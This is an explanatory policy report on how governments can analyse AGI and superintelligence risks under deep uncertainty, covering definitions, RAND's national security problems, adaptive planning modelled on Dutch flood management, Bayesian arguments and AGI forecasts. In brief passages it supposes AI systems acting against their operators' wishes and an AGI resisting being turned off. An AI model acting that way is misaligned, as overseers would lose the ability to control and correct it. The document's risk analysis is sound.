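# How governments can analyse the risks of AGI and superintelligence under deep uncertainty

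## What a government would be analysing, and why it might need its own analysis

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that performs most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for either. The people who build and study AI disagree about when such systems might arrive and, just as much, about what would happen next. Defence strategies, emergency plans and large computer purchases run for years, so governments already make choices that depend on these questions, whether or not anyone in government has studied them.

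In 2026 officials began to worry about a related idea, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. It is one way AGI might lead to superintelligence. The *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, Britain's state body for testing advanced AI, distinguishes it from "AI R&D automation", the growing delegation of research work to AI. This delegation is already common. AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The Institute uses "recursive self-improvement" only for the full automation of this process, but it sees risks in partial automation too. Faster research could leave too little time to measure what new systems can do and test their safeguards, and the more of the work AI does,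 the more each generation of systems shapes the next. The Institute also acknowledges that progress could slow down.

### What the choice of definition changes

Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation with a long history in defence analysis, defined AGI by capability in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He described it as human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Other people define it by economic effect. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, gives the examples of $100 billion in profits and world economic growth of 10 per cent.

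Suppose a company trains a system that matches skilled staff at nearly all desk work, and keeps it in-house for six months. AGI has then arrived by the capability definition but not by the economic one, because the system would affect profits and growth only later, perhaps much later. A state would already want to know what the system can do, who can access it and how well the company guards it. An official who watched only profit and growth figures would be likely to notice job losses but unlikely to notice that a foreign intelligence service had stolen the model. Conversely, a company could meet the economic definition by earning $100 billion from a bundle of narrow products that nobody would call general.

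One problem with a capability definition is that nobody may be able to tell when a system has met it. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Mitre and Predd, calls the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable". About 80 people from government, industry and research had the same difficulty at a meeting in the US Capitol in September 2025, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). One speaker defined AGI as general cognitive labour that a state or company could scale up at will, another as a "deception machine" that leaves governments permanently uncertain, and another as a system that automates AI research. The Federation suggests that planners drop the single threshold and watch for particular abilities, such as automating research and development or working alone over long periods. This approach is probably more usable for a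 state, because it replaces a date that experts dispute with several abilities that can be tested.

### The questions a state would have to answer

Whatever definition it picks, a state needs to know what AI systems can do, how fast that is changing, what harms could follow and how it could respond to each. Even present abilities are hard to judge, because systems do very well at some tasks and fail badly at others that seem similar, and good test results often do not carry over to ordinary working conditions. The harms fall into five broad categories, and each requires different knowledge.

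| Possible harm | What a state would have to find out | What it might be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Which attacks AI puts within reach of people who could not mount them before | Limit access to the most dangerous systems; strengthen cyber and biological defences |
| Loss of control | Whether systems act against their operators' wishes, and whether anyone would notice in time | Secure the means and the legal power to shut systems down |
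| Concentration of power | Who commands the strongest systems, and which laws bind them | Use competition law; place limits on officials' own use |
| Economic disruption | Which jobs, firms and tax receipts rest on work that AI could do | Change taxes, benefits and training |
| Conflict between states | What rivals believe about AI's military value, and how they would act on that belief | Open crisis channels; negotiate limits; deter |

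Analysts can agree on the facts in such a table and still reach opposite conclusions. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a Federation of American Scientists booklet for policymakers by Andrew Reddie and two co-authors, gives the example of AI tools that speed up cyberattacks. A reader who thinks AI is mostly hype will find the worry overrated. Someone who sees AI as a "normal" technology, powerful but slow to spread through institutions, may expect defences to catch up over a couple of decades. A reader who takes superintelligence seriously may expect autonomous attacks beyond human control in the near future and want drastic regulation. The booklet therefore recommends that policymakers ask anyone with a proposal what evidence would change their mind, and whether they expect that evidence to arrive in time to act on it.

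In his testimony, Mitre considered one such set of questions from the standpoint of national security. He began by asking what the US government would do if a leading laboratory announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of humans, "at the touch of a button". He then set out five problems.

- **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give one side a decisive advantage. Mitre's example is a system so good at finding flaws in an enemy's cyberdefences that a first strike leaves the enemy no means of striking back in kind. A state would have to ask whether a rival could get there first, and whether its own means of retaliation would survive.
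- **Systemic shifts.** AGI might change what makes a country strong, for instance by favouring forces that hide over forces that search, or mass over precision. Military history suggests to Mitre that adopting a technology well counts for more than inventing it. Much of the analysis here would concern the state's own armed forces and how quickly they change.
- **Empowered nonexperts.** An AI "malicious mentor" could explain to an amateur, step by step, how to make a dangerous weapon. Knowing how to build a weapon is a long way from building it, as Mitre grants, so the useful question is which practical barriers remain and how fast they are falling.
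- **Artificial entities.** An AGI might act with enough independence to count as an actor in its own right, and in the extreme case resist being turned off. A state would need to know whether it could detect such a system and who could stop it.
- **Instability.** Countries and companies that race towards AGI might stumble into conflict on the way. What governments believe about AGI, and about each other's intentions, could matter as much as the technology.

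A state might face an AGI crisis even if AGI proved impossible to build, because a rival's mistaken belief about AGI would be enough to cause one. Analysing the risk is therefore partly a job for intelligence services.

RAND's list is incomplete as a guide for a whole government. Mitre wrote it for a defence audience, and it leaves out mass unemployment and the concentration of domestic power in a few hands. A government also cannot give each problem to a separate department and add up the answers, because progress on one problem could worsen another, as Mitre warned in a talk summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For example, a country that rushed its own programme because it feared a rival's wonder weapon would intensify the race that makes conflict more likely.

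### What analytic capacity consists of

To answer such questions for itself, a state needs analytic capacity, meaning the people, access, methods and routes to decision-makers that let it form its own judgement of a risk. It needs people who can read technical results critically, and others who know deterrence, disease or labour markets. They need access to AI systems before release, and to information about how companies use them internally. They also need methods for reaching a defensible judgement when the tests are partial and the experts disagree. Finally, somebody with the power to act must read the results in time to use them. The four-page letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) addressed to the British prime minister on 29 November is about as short a route as a technical body could have. Each part depends on the others, since skilled staff without access have to rely on companies'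 public statements, and even an excellent assessment does little good if only a junior official reads it.

Analytic capacity is separate from regulation. A regulator tells companies what to do, whereas an analyst tells the government what is happening, and the government may then decide to do nothing. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the Institute does not wish to mandate requirements for developers. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, similarly separates "situational awareness", its term for the ability to monitor AI and understand its implications, from the abilities to make policy quickly and respond to incidents. Analysis and regulation are harder to separate in practice. The same report calls for officials to prepare a plan for compulsory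 information-sharing and testing in case voluntary arrangements fail, and the analysts' access would then rest on legal force.

This analysis is also separate from the government's own use of AI. Hands-on work surely helps people judge what a system can do, but a tax office can run chatbots for years without learning anything about loss of control or forming a view on where AI is heading. Mitre recommends that US national security staff both understand the current technology and experiment with it in search of military uses.

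### Whether outside evidence is enough

Governments can already read a good deal about AI that others have produced, including forecasts, academic papers and developers' own reports. But the developers hold the evidence behind their reports. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, conceded that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI laboratories. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offered three measures to give the public a better view: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. At a conference on 3 December, Michael Sellitto, an Anthropic policy official, said that laboratories' internal models sometimes run weeks or even a couple of months ahead of public knowledge, according to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's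 Self-Improvement* (2026). Inc. Russia (2026) reports a similar point in the AI Security Institute's letter, which says that companies use their strongest models in-house for months before release and may never release some of them, so officials risk learning about them late.

Developers also have an interest in how others read their evidence. Sellitto said that Claude led about 3 per cent of the work of building a new model in March and 26 per cent by August. The figure may well be right, but Anthropic chose the measure, did the counting, and cites the result while asking for legal limits on the whole industry. Another company might want to look advanced to its investors, or safe to its regulators, and an outside reader has no easy way to correct for any of this. Egan and her co-authors add that companies lack the security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage these risks in the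 national interest, and they expect companies to share less voluntarily as the drawbacks of openness grow. In October 2026 the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework to make firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

Forecasts have a different weakness. A forecaster can say something about AI in general, but no outsider knows how exposed a particular state is. To take an invented example, suppose a sound published study finds that AI tools will double serious cyberattacks on any government, from 20 a year to 40. State A stops 95 per cent of them, and each success costs it £10 million. State B stops 80 per cent, and each success costs it £50 million because its benefit payments all run through one old system. A's expected yearly loss rises from £10 million to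 £20 million, while B's rises from £200 million to £400 million. The extra loss is twenty times larger in B, and the information that explains why is in B's own records, if it is recorded anywhere. After an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, which the government suspects AI tools enabled, the prime minister ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*), a review that no AI company or forecaster could have supplied.

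There is still a good case for relying on outside research. An AI model behaves much the same in Lisbon as in London, so one competent laboratory can test it for many countries. Much of this research is free. Britain's AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 advanced systems, shares findings in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and now has instructions to open its expertise to other countries. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out where experts agree and disagree about automated AI research, and what evidence could settle their disputes. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, covers futures that include AGI or superintelligence within five years. A small state that hired twenty people to repeat all this would probably do it worse, and would draw scarce specialists away from places that do it well. It might also still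 have to rely on data reported by developers. The British institute has better access than most, but Inc. Russia notes that much of the data in its letter still came from developers' own assessments.

This argument is strong for questions about what AI systems can do, but much weaker for everything else a state has to decide. A government cannot learn from other people's research which of its services would fail, what its particular rivals intend, or how much disruption its citizens would tolerate. Those who produce the research also decide when to share it, and an ally may withhold whatever it considers secret. This suggests that most countries need a small team that can question outside findings and combine them with what the state knows about itself, which is far less than a national testing laboratory. Some people would not fund even that team. The Federation of American Scientists' account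 of the Capitol meeting records the view that AGI is too incoherent or too distant to deserve policymakers' sustained attention now.

By early December 2026, the two countries with the most developed arrangements, Britain and the United States, had official bodies at work. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and its prime minister, who warned on 30 November of a "dangerous tipping point", has announced an AI Cabinet Committee that he will chair. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) identifies the Institute's American counterpart as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A US federal task force under Jay Clayton handles the government's relationship with developers.

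## Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In everyday speech, a risk is any harm that might happen. Decision theorists use the word more narrowly, for situations in which someone knows the possible outcomes and how likely each is. A roulette player, for example, cannot tell where the ball will land but can work out the odds of every bet. If a flood that would cost a town £500 million has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the expected loss is £5 million a year, and the town can compare that figure with the cost of a better flood wall.

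In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished calculable risk from uncertainty, which nobody can calculate. John Maynard Keynes later gave the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead as examples of uncertainty, and saw no scientific basis for putting a probability on either. Governments often face a further difficulty when the people who must decide together each have their own calculation and reject everyone else's.

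*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines deep uncertainty as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, which model describes how the main forces interact, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. The definition joins these three with "and/or", so any one of them is enough. Two ministers who accept the same forecast of growth and job losses, but disagree about whether the growth is worth the losses, already face deep uncertainty. Later writers on decision making under deep uncertainty have kept the core of this definition and added that a situation can become deeply uncertain over time, as people respond to events that nobody foresaw.

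### Levels of uncertainty

Warren Walker of Delft University of Technology and his colleagues put uncertainty on a scale from complete certainty to total ignorance, with four levels in between.

| Level | What people know | Everyday example | Usual way of deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The future is clear enough that nobody needs to measure the doubt | Putting the bins out for the weekly collection | Rely on past experience |
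| 2 | The possible futures have usable probabilities | Choosing a supermarket queue | Pick what is best on average |
| 3 | There are a few plausible futures, without probabilities | Keeping an umbrella in the car | Pick what works acceptably in most of them |
| 4 | There are many plausible futures, or people know only that they do not know | Choosing a profession | Make a start, watch what happens and adjust |

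Walker and his colleagues use "deep uncertainty" only for level 4. The 2003 definition is wider, because it would also cover level 3 cases where nobody can supply the probabilities or people can't agree on them. A level describes a person's knowledge as much as what they are uncertain about. In the umbrella example, a driver who checks the weather forecast moves from level 3 to level 2. A subject as broad as AGI can therefore be at several levels at once.

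### Whether AGI qualifies

Disagreement about the model is easy to find. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, gave officials five futures for testing policies, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off by 2030. Progress slows in two of them, but in one AI causes little disruption, while in the other it is widely adopted and its harms are hard to contain with security measures. So even people who agreed about the pace of progress could disagree about its effects.

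The probabilities are also unsettled. GO-Science chose not to estimate how likely each of its futures is. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) reports that the OECD likewise holds that the paths to 2030, from a plateau to faster progress, cannot be assigned probabilities, and considers the evidence too weak to exclude any of them. Individual experts publish forecasts, but their timelines differ by orders of magnitude, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026).

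People agree more about the value of the outcomes, at least at the extremes, since almost everyone would want to avoid a catastrophe. They disagree about how much danger to accept in return for the benefits, and about who should bear the losses. In GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, the economy grows substantially, many people lose their jobs, and AI systems that do not act as intended pose severe risks. Some governments would sacrifice a great deal to avoid that future, while others would move quickly to get the growth. GO-Science observes that the United States has shifted from putting safety first to putting growth first.

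AGI therefore qualifies on all three grounds, but not every question about it is deeply uncertain, and a government that treated them all alike would throw away useful knowledge. Investment is one of the better-understood areas. On GO-Science's figures, capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and since data centres take time to build, planners can foresee some of the supply of computing power. Some trends in what AI systems can do are also measurable. METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that the system completes at a given success rate. For software tasks at a 50 per cent success rate, GO-Science puts the best systems' horizon at about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold rise, or one doubling roughly every three months. The figure covers one kind of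 work at partial reliability, and GO-Science warns against reading it as equal autonomy elsewhere, but it can be debated like any other measurement.

There is no comparable evidence on whether methods of controlling today's systems will work on much more capable ones. GO-Science expects systems to become harder to evaluate as they improve, so governments could have less evidence when they need it most. The reactions of other states are even harder to study, because a rival's behaviour depends on what its leaders believe about AI and about everyone else's plans, and they may change course if they learn what the analysts' own government intends to do.

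### What more data can settle

More data can resolve a good deal of uncertainty, but not all of it. Lempert and colleagues use climate change as an example: scientists might gather enough evidence on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases to convince any reasonable party, but they cannot do the same for the chance that some new technology will make cutting emissions much cheaper. GO-Science's justification for using scenarios is therefore wrong if taken literally: "Unlike risk, uncertainty cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities." More data does not resolve risk either, because someone who knows the odds at roulette perfectly still cannot say where the ball will land.

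Questions about AGI divide in a similar way. Companies already know how much of their research AI performs, so a government that lacks this figure mainly needs access to it. Researchers can test whether an AI system helps amateurs carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure, by giving some volunteers the system and others only a search engine. Tests of current control methods can show how they fail now, but provide much weaker evidence about systems that nobody has built. Data collected today cannot settle what a foreign government will do in a crisis three years from now, because its leaders have not decided.

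GO-Science's experience supports a milder version of its claim. When it updated its 2023 scenarios for the 2026 edition, it rewrote the whole evidence base but concluded that the original list of critical uncertainties still held, with small adjustments. Three years of data had changed what officials knew about each uncertainty, but they removed none from the list. The stronger wording could do harm if a finance ministry took it as a reason not to pay for testing.

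### Two ways of planning

The traditional method is to predict, then act. Analysts list the options, work out the consequences of each, weight those consequences by likelihood and recommend the option with the best average result. Lempert and colleagues grant that this has worked well in finance, engineering and much of public policy. It works badly when the prediction misses something important. Most forecasts of traffic through the Channel Tunnel left out competition from low-cost airlines and price cuts by the ferry companies, and twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994 it still carried fewer passengers than forecast.

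The alternative is to monitor, then adapt. Planners choose first steps that would be tolerable in many futures and prepare further steps for later. They also decide which developments would show that the plan's assumptions no longer hold, watch for those developments, and change the plan when they appear.

Suppose a town may need a high sea barrier in thirty years, or a low one may be enough. The high barrier costs £100 million today. The low one costs £40 million, with foundations that would let the town raise it later for another £80 million. If *p* is the chance that the town will need the extra height, building the low barrier first costs 40 + 80*p* on average (in millions of pounds, ignoring interest). This is cheaper than building the high barrier now whenever *p* is below 75 per cent, so the town can choose it without agreeing on a precise value of *p*. But the saving disappears if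 raising the barrier takes ten years and the town has only five years' warning.

Monitoring and adapting also takes money and attention, and is worthwhile mainly when uncertainty is deep, planners have many options, and the system is too complicated for experts to judge by intuition. Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments still prepare for AI mostly by predicting, and count both national risk registers and the testing of new models as examples. The second example seems doubtful, because a test result can inform a forecast but can equally be one of the developments that planners monitor under a flexible plan.

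Xavier calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma", a term from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments may lock in measures that work badly if they act early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait. They can ease the dilemma by taking small steps and planning to revise them, provided the steps do some good and the revisions come in time.

### Flood planning in the Netherlands

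Dutch water managers have planned in this way since 2011, when they adopted "adaptive delta management", according to *The practice of Adaptive Delta Management in the Netherlands* (de Jong, de Vries and Timmermans, 2021). Nobody knows how fast the sea will rise, and large defences take decades to build. According to the Delta Programme's *Adaptive delta management*, planners keep several strategies ready, called adaptation pathways, and try to make sure that the country can switch between them, rather than fixing every measure for the next 50 to 100 years.

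Some of the measures are easy to adjust, unlike a sea wall. The national water agency planned to put about eleven million cubic metres of sand on the coast each year from 2022 to 2027. The Delta Programme described this plan as "for the time being", and the agency can add more sand, use less or put it somewhere else.

Since 2017 a Signal Group of experts from six institutions, including the weather institute and the statistics office, has tracked eight indicators and reported every year on whether anything calls for a change of strategy. One signal was that sea level rise might be accelerating. The responsible minister first responded, in 2019, by setting up a research programme lasting several years. Its researchers studied what would happen at particular amounts of sea level rise, such as one metre, and used climate scenarios only to estimate when the sea might reach those levels. A new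 scenario therefore changes the estimated dates but not the findings about the defences. Analysts of AGI could use the same method, asking which public services or safeguards would fail once AI systems could do a particular thing, and treating the question of when that might happen separately.

Dutch officials can adjust the strategies annually, and they review the whole programme every six years. The second review began in mid-2023, according to *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions* by HHNK, a regional water authority. Co Verdaas, the commissioner in charge, presented the result in September 2026, and the infrastructure ministry said that carrying on as before "is not an option". DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) reports that he wants spending to rise from about 1 per cent of GDP to at least 2 per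 cent, with new pumps, changes in land use and an early start on replacing the Maeslantkering, the storm surge barrier near Rotterdam. Officials still use ordinary prediction in the plan. They expect the first replacement of the great barriers between 2070 and 2100 because the structures will be worn out by then, however much the sea rises. The government's draft strategy for adapting to climate change extends the flexible approach to housing, farming and nature. The speed of climate change determines which choices come up and when, according to Rijksoverheid's *Volgende stap om Nederland weerbaar te houden bij klimaatverandering* (2026).

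The Dutch case is good evidence that a state can run such a system for years and act on its findings, but weaker evidence that the system is better than the alternatives. Ten years after it was introduced, De Jong and colleagues wrote that little was known about how it worked in practice. A doubled bill may also mean either that the review worked as intended or that earlier planners put off too much.

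AI is also harder to plan for than sea level rise. AI developers went from the first ChatGPT to systems that work for hours on their own in about three years, half of one Dutch review cycle. Anyone can measure the sea level, but AI companies hold much of the evidence that a government would want to monitor. Publishing a plan could also change how fast AI develops, while it has no effect on how fast the sea rises. A state that wanted to copy the Dutch method for AI would need much shorter review cycles, better access to evidence and preparations that it could complete within months.

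### The Bayesian objection

Many statisticians and economists would object to planning without probabilities. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a person can hold about anything, including an event that has never happened.

1. A government cannot avoid choosing. If it postpones a safeguard, the country goes without it, just as it would if ministers had rejected it.
2. Every choice implies something about probability. Suppose that £50 million would buy a safeguard against a £10 billion loss from an AI accident. On average the safeguard pays for itself if the chance of the accident is above 0.5 per cent, so a government that refuses it acts as if the chance were lower.
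3. Choices that imply conflicting probabilities waste money. Suppose that one department refuses this safeguard while another spends £500 million to prevent a separate £10 billion loss from the same accident, which makes sense only if the chance is above 5 per cent. By buying the cheap safeguard and refusing the expensive one, the government would have had equal protection for £450 million less, whatever the true chance.
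4. Since a government acts as if it had probabilities, it should state them, so that other people can criticise them and correct them as evidence arrives.

Lempert and colleagues concede that formal decision analysis is the only logically consistent basis for a decision when its assumptions hold. In the similar dispute over climate scenarios, Bayesians also make the practical point that if experts decline to give probabilities, people who know less will supply their own.

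The argument is weakest where it infers a probability from a choice. A government that refuses the £50 million safeguard has acted as if the chance were below 0.5 per cent, but that could mean 0.4 per cent or one in a billion. If ministers refused because they doubted that the safeguard would work, the refusal may not even show that they thought the chance was below 0.5 per cent.

One reply is therefore to state a range of probabilities, which philosophers call imprecise probabilities. Suppose the evidence supports nothing narrower than 0.1 to 10 per cent, so that the expected loss lies between £10 million and £1 billion. Whichever probability in the range is right, a £5 million safeguard is worth buying and a £2 billion one is not. A range seems a more honest report of thin evidence than a single figure. But it doesn't settle whether to buy the £50 million safeguard, and ministers must still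 decide. Two departments using the range separately could also repeat the £450 million mistake, because 0.5 and 5 per cent both fall inside it.

Another reply is that the argument describes a single agent, whereas a cabinet has several members who may disagree. Suppose one minister puts the chance at 0.1 per cent and another at 10 per cent. Their average is about 5 per cent, which neither believes, and it would justify a safeguard costing £400 million. If a third minister agrees with the first, the average drops to 3.4 per cent and no longer justifies the safeguard. Lempert and colleagues add that people who want a particular policy will choose the probabilities that favour it. Bayesians can fairly answer that the same people could slant a scenario just as easily, and that a stated probability is at least easy to see and challenge. With AGI, though, there are few repeated events that could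 show whose probabilities were more accurate.

The probabilities may also make little difference to the decision. In the barrier example, planners who thought the chance was 10 per cent would build the same thing as planners who thought it was 60 per cent. Mengesha and colleagues looked for something similar in AI crises. They rated state capabilities, the things a government can do in a crisis, against a set of scenarios and ranked them under several decision rules. Most rules gave nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries close to the top. A rule that counted only decisive capabilities changed the order. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified as decisive in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing AI systems already in use.

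This pilot covers 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, and the team treats the ranking as tentative. It tested different attitudes to risk more than different beliefs about likelihood. It counted every scenario equally, which a Bayesian would say amounts to giving each the same probability. The researchers accept that a government could add forecasts back in by weighting the scenarios.

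The Bayesian case is strongest when one body must make a single large choice that it cannot take in stages or reverse, and when several departments are spending money to address the same danger. It is much less persuasive when many parties must agree, the evidence supports only a wide range of probabilities, and cheap first steps would leave later choices open. Even then, officials can use Bayesian arithmetic without committing to a forecast. They can calculate how likely an event would have to be for a measure to pay for itself, then ask whether everyone involved in the decision puts the probability on the same side of that threshold.

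## What forecasts of AGI can and cannot tell a government

A calculation of that kind still needs probabilities. For AGI, most of them come from published timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a defined level. A timeline should be given as a range of dates with probabilities. For RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the main forecasting methods in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, without endorsing any date. They disclose that language models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did the primary drafting, while people set the outline, checked the references and revised the text. The checkers found that the drafts cited papers that did not exist and conflated distinct concepts. At least one conflation seems to have reached print, concerning the definition behind the review's most prominent date.

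### How each method produces a date

The longest series of expert surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 questioned researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The questions hardly change between rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so readers can compare the answers over time. Some respondents give the years by which they think a milestone has a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being reached, such as 2032, 2045 and 2090. Others give the chance that it will be reached within fixed numbers of years. An analyst fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combines the curves. The headline date is the year in which the combined curve reaches 50 per cent. Fitting and combining the curves both require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*,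 so two analysts could get different dates from the same answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute instead surveys the same people repeatedly. *Introducing LEAP* describes the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records at predicting world events).

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus take predictions from anyone and score them for accuracy. Under one common rule, the penalty is the square of the gap between the stated probability and what happened. A forecaster who gave 80 per cent to an event that occurs loses 0.04, and one who gave 20 per cent loses 0.64, so forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. On prediction markets people bet money, and the price serves as the probability. Metaculus has a good record on short-term, well-specified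 questions, but forecasts about AGI may not be scored for decades. The platform also has to define AGI by a test that can be checked. Sarma and colleagues expect such a test to be easier to satisfy than the broad idea of AGI, which would make platforms' dates earlier than those of surveys.

Models based on computing power estimate how much computation it would take to train an AGI and when someone will be able to afford it. In the best-known one, Biological Anchors (2020), Ajeya Cotra based the amount on biology, for instance on estimates of how much computation a human brain performs. She then projected how fast spending would rise, chips would get cheaper and training methods would improve, and used these projections to estimate the year in which someone could afford the required computation.

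Suppose AGI requires 10,000 times the computation of the largest training run so far. Developers have increased the computation in their leading runs at least fourfold a year since 2010, and at that pace they would reach the requirement in just under 7 years. If AGI requires 100 million times the largest run, they would need 13 years, or 27 if growth also slowed to a doubling each year. Estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude, so the forecast date depends heavily on a number that nobody can check. Nobody has shown that as much computation as the brain uses is enough for AGI either. Cotra's median forecast moved from about 2050 to about 2040 within two years. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, bases its model on the measured relationship between computation and performance instead of on biology. In March 2026, the model gave a median of about 2033.

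Another method extends a measured trend. An analyst takes a series such as METR's time horizons, fits a growth rate, picks a value that would count as AGI or a step towards it, and calculates when the trend will reach that value. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues estimated that AI agents would manage week-long projects by the late 2020s if the long-run trend continued, or by late 2026 or early 2027 if the faster recent trend did. These forecasts rest on the best data, but the analyst still has to choose the value, and extending a trend cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

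All these methods rely on recent progress or on people who follow it closely. As a check, Tom Davidson asked in 2021 how likely AGI would seem to someone who knew little more than how long people had tried and failed. The simplest version uses Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* years of failure. If we count from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, the usual starting point for AI research, *n* is now 70, so the chance is 1 in 72 for next year and about 25 per cent by 2050. Davidson's more elaborate versions give central dates from the 2030s to the middle of the century. The earliest dates allow for the rapid growth in computing power.

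### The latest figures

The newest forecasts are of different things, so each date means little without its definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's most recent answers on AGI. AI Impacts collected answers to its latest survey in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, reports the views of participants in the group's forecasting survey for 2025. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) covers a poll of researchers by the publication Cybernews.

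| Forecast | What would count | When people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | A commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if it happens, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065 |
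| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if it happens, 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 50% by 2042 |
| Metaculus | A general AI system under the site's own test | Early 2026 | Median about 2033 |
| AI Futures Project survey | AI better than people at every cognitive task | Survey for 2025 | Median 2030 |
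| Cybernews | A system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | October 2026 | 22% say it exists; another 44% expect it within five years |

In the first row, 2050 is the year by which AGI is 50 per cent likely to have arrived, assuming it arrives this century. The median expert puts the chance of it arriving this century at 80 per cent, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 per cent (half of 80) and does not reach 50 per cent until around 2057.

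The samples also differ. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses, received replies from about 10 per cent, and included 1,580 respondents in its analysis. Its researchers think the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it samples from. Cybernews had only 103 respondents, and some of their answers are hard to reconcile. About 52 per cent thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 66 per cent thought it already exists or will within five years, so at least 18 per cent must have held both views.

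The AI Futures Project's researchers have moved their forecasts both later and earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of their 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, had shifted his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 by the end of that year. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a rapid series of AI systems improving their successors, so the 2027 date in that title is not directly comparable with any in the table.

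### How wording moves the answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 AI Impacts survey, shows how much forecasts depend on the question asked. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, if science continued without disruption. For the full automation of labour, the 50 per cent date was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues add that asking about the same milestone in different ways can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

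They attribute the 69-year gap to deployment, since full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". That explanation looks wrong, because the survey asked when machines could do the work of all occupations, not when employers would have them do it. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every task in every job, so the two dates should be close together. In the 2024 round they were still 56 years apart, and the survey's researchers say it is unclear why. Much of the gap may come from people responding differently to the words "tasks" and "occupations". A finance ministry that plans around the 2116 date for occupations and a defence ministry that plans around the 2047 date for tasks might then be relying on the same experts' views of nearly the same event.

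The RAND review contains a similar slip. Its summary correctly describes 2047 as the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task. A later chapter attaches that date to an older definition that is much easier to meet, AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". An official who read only that chapter would think that experts expected AI to reach an average worker's abilities in 2047.

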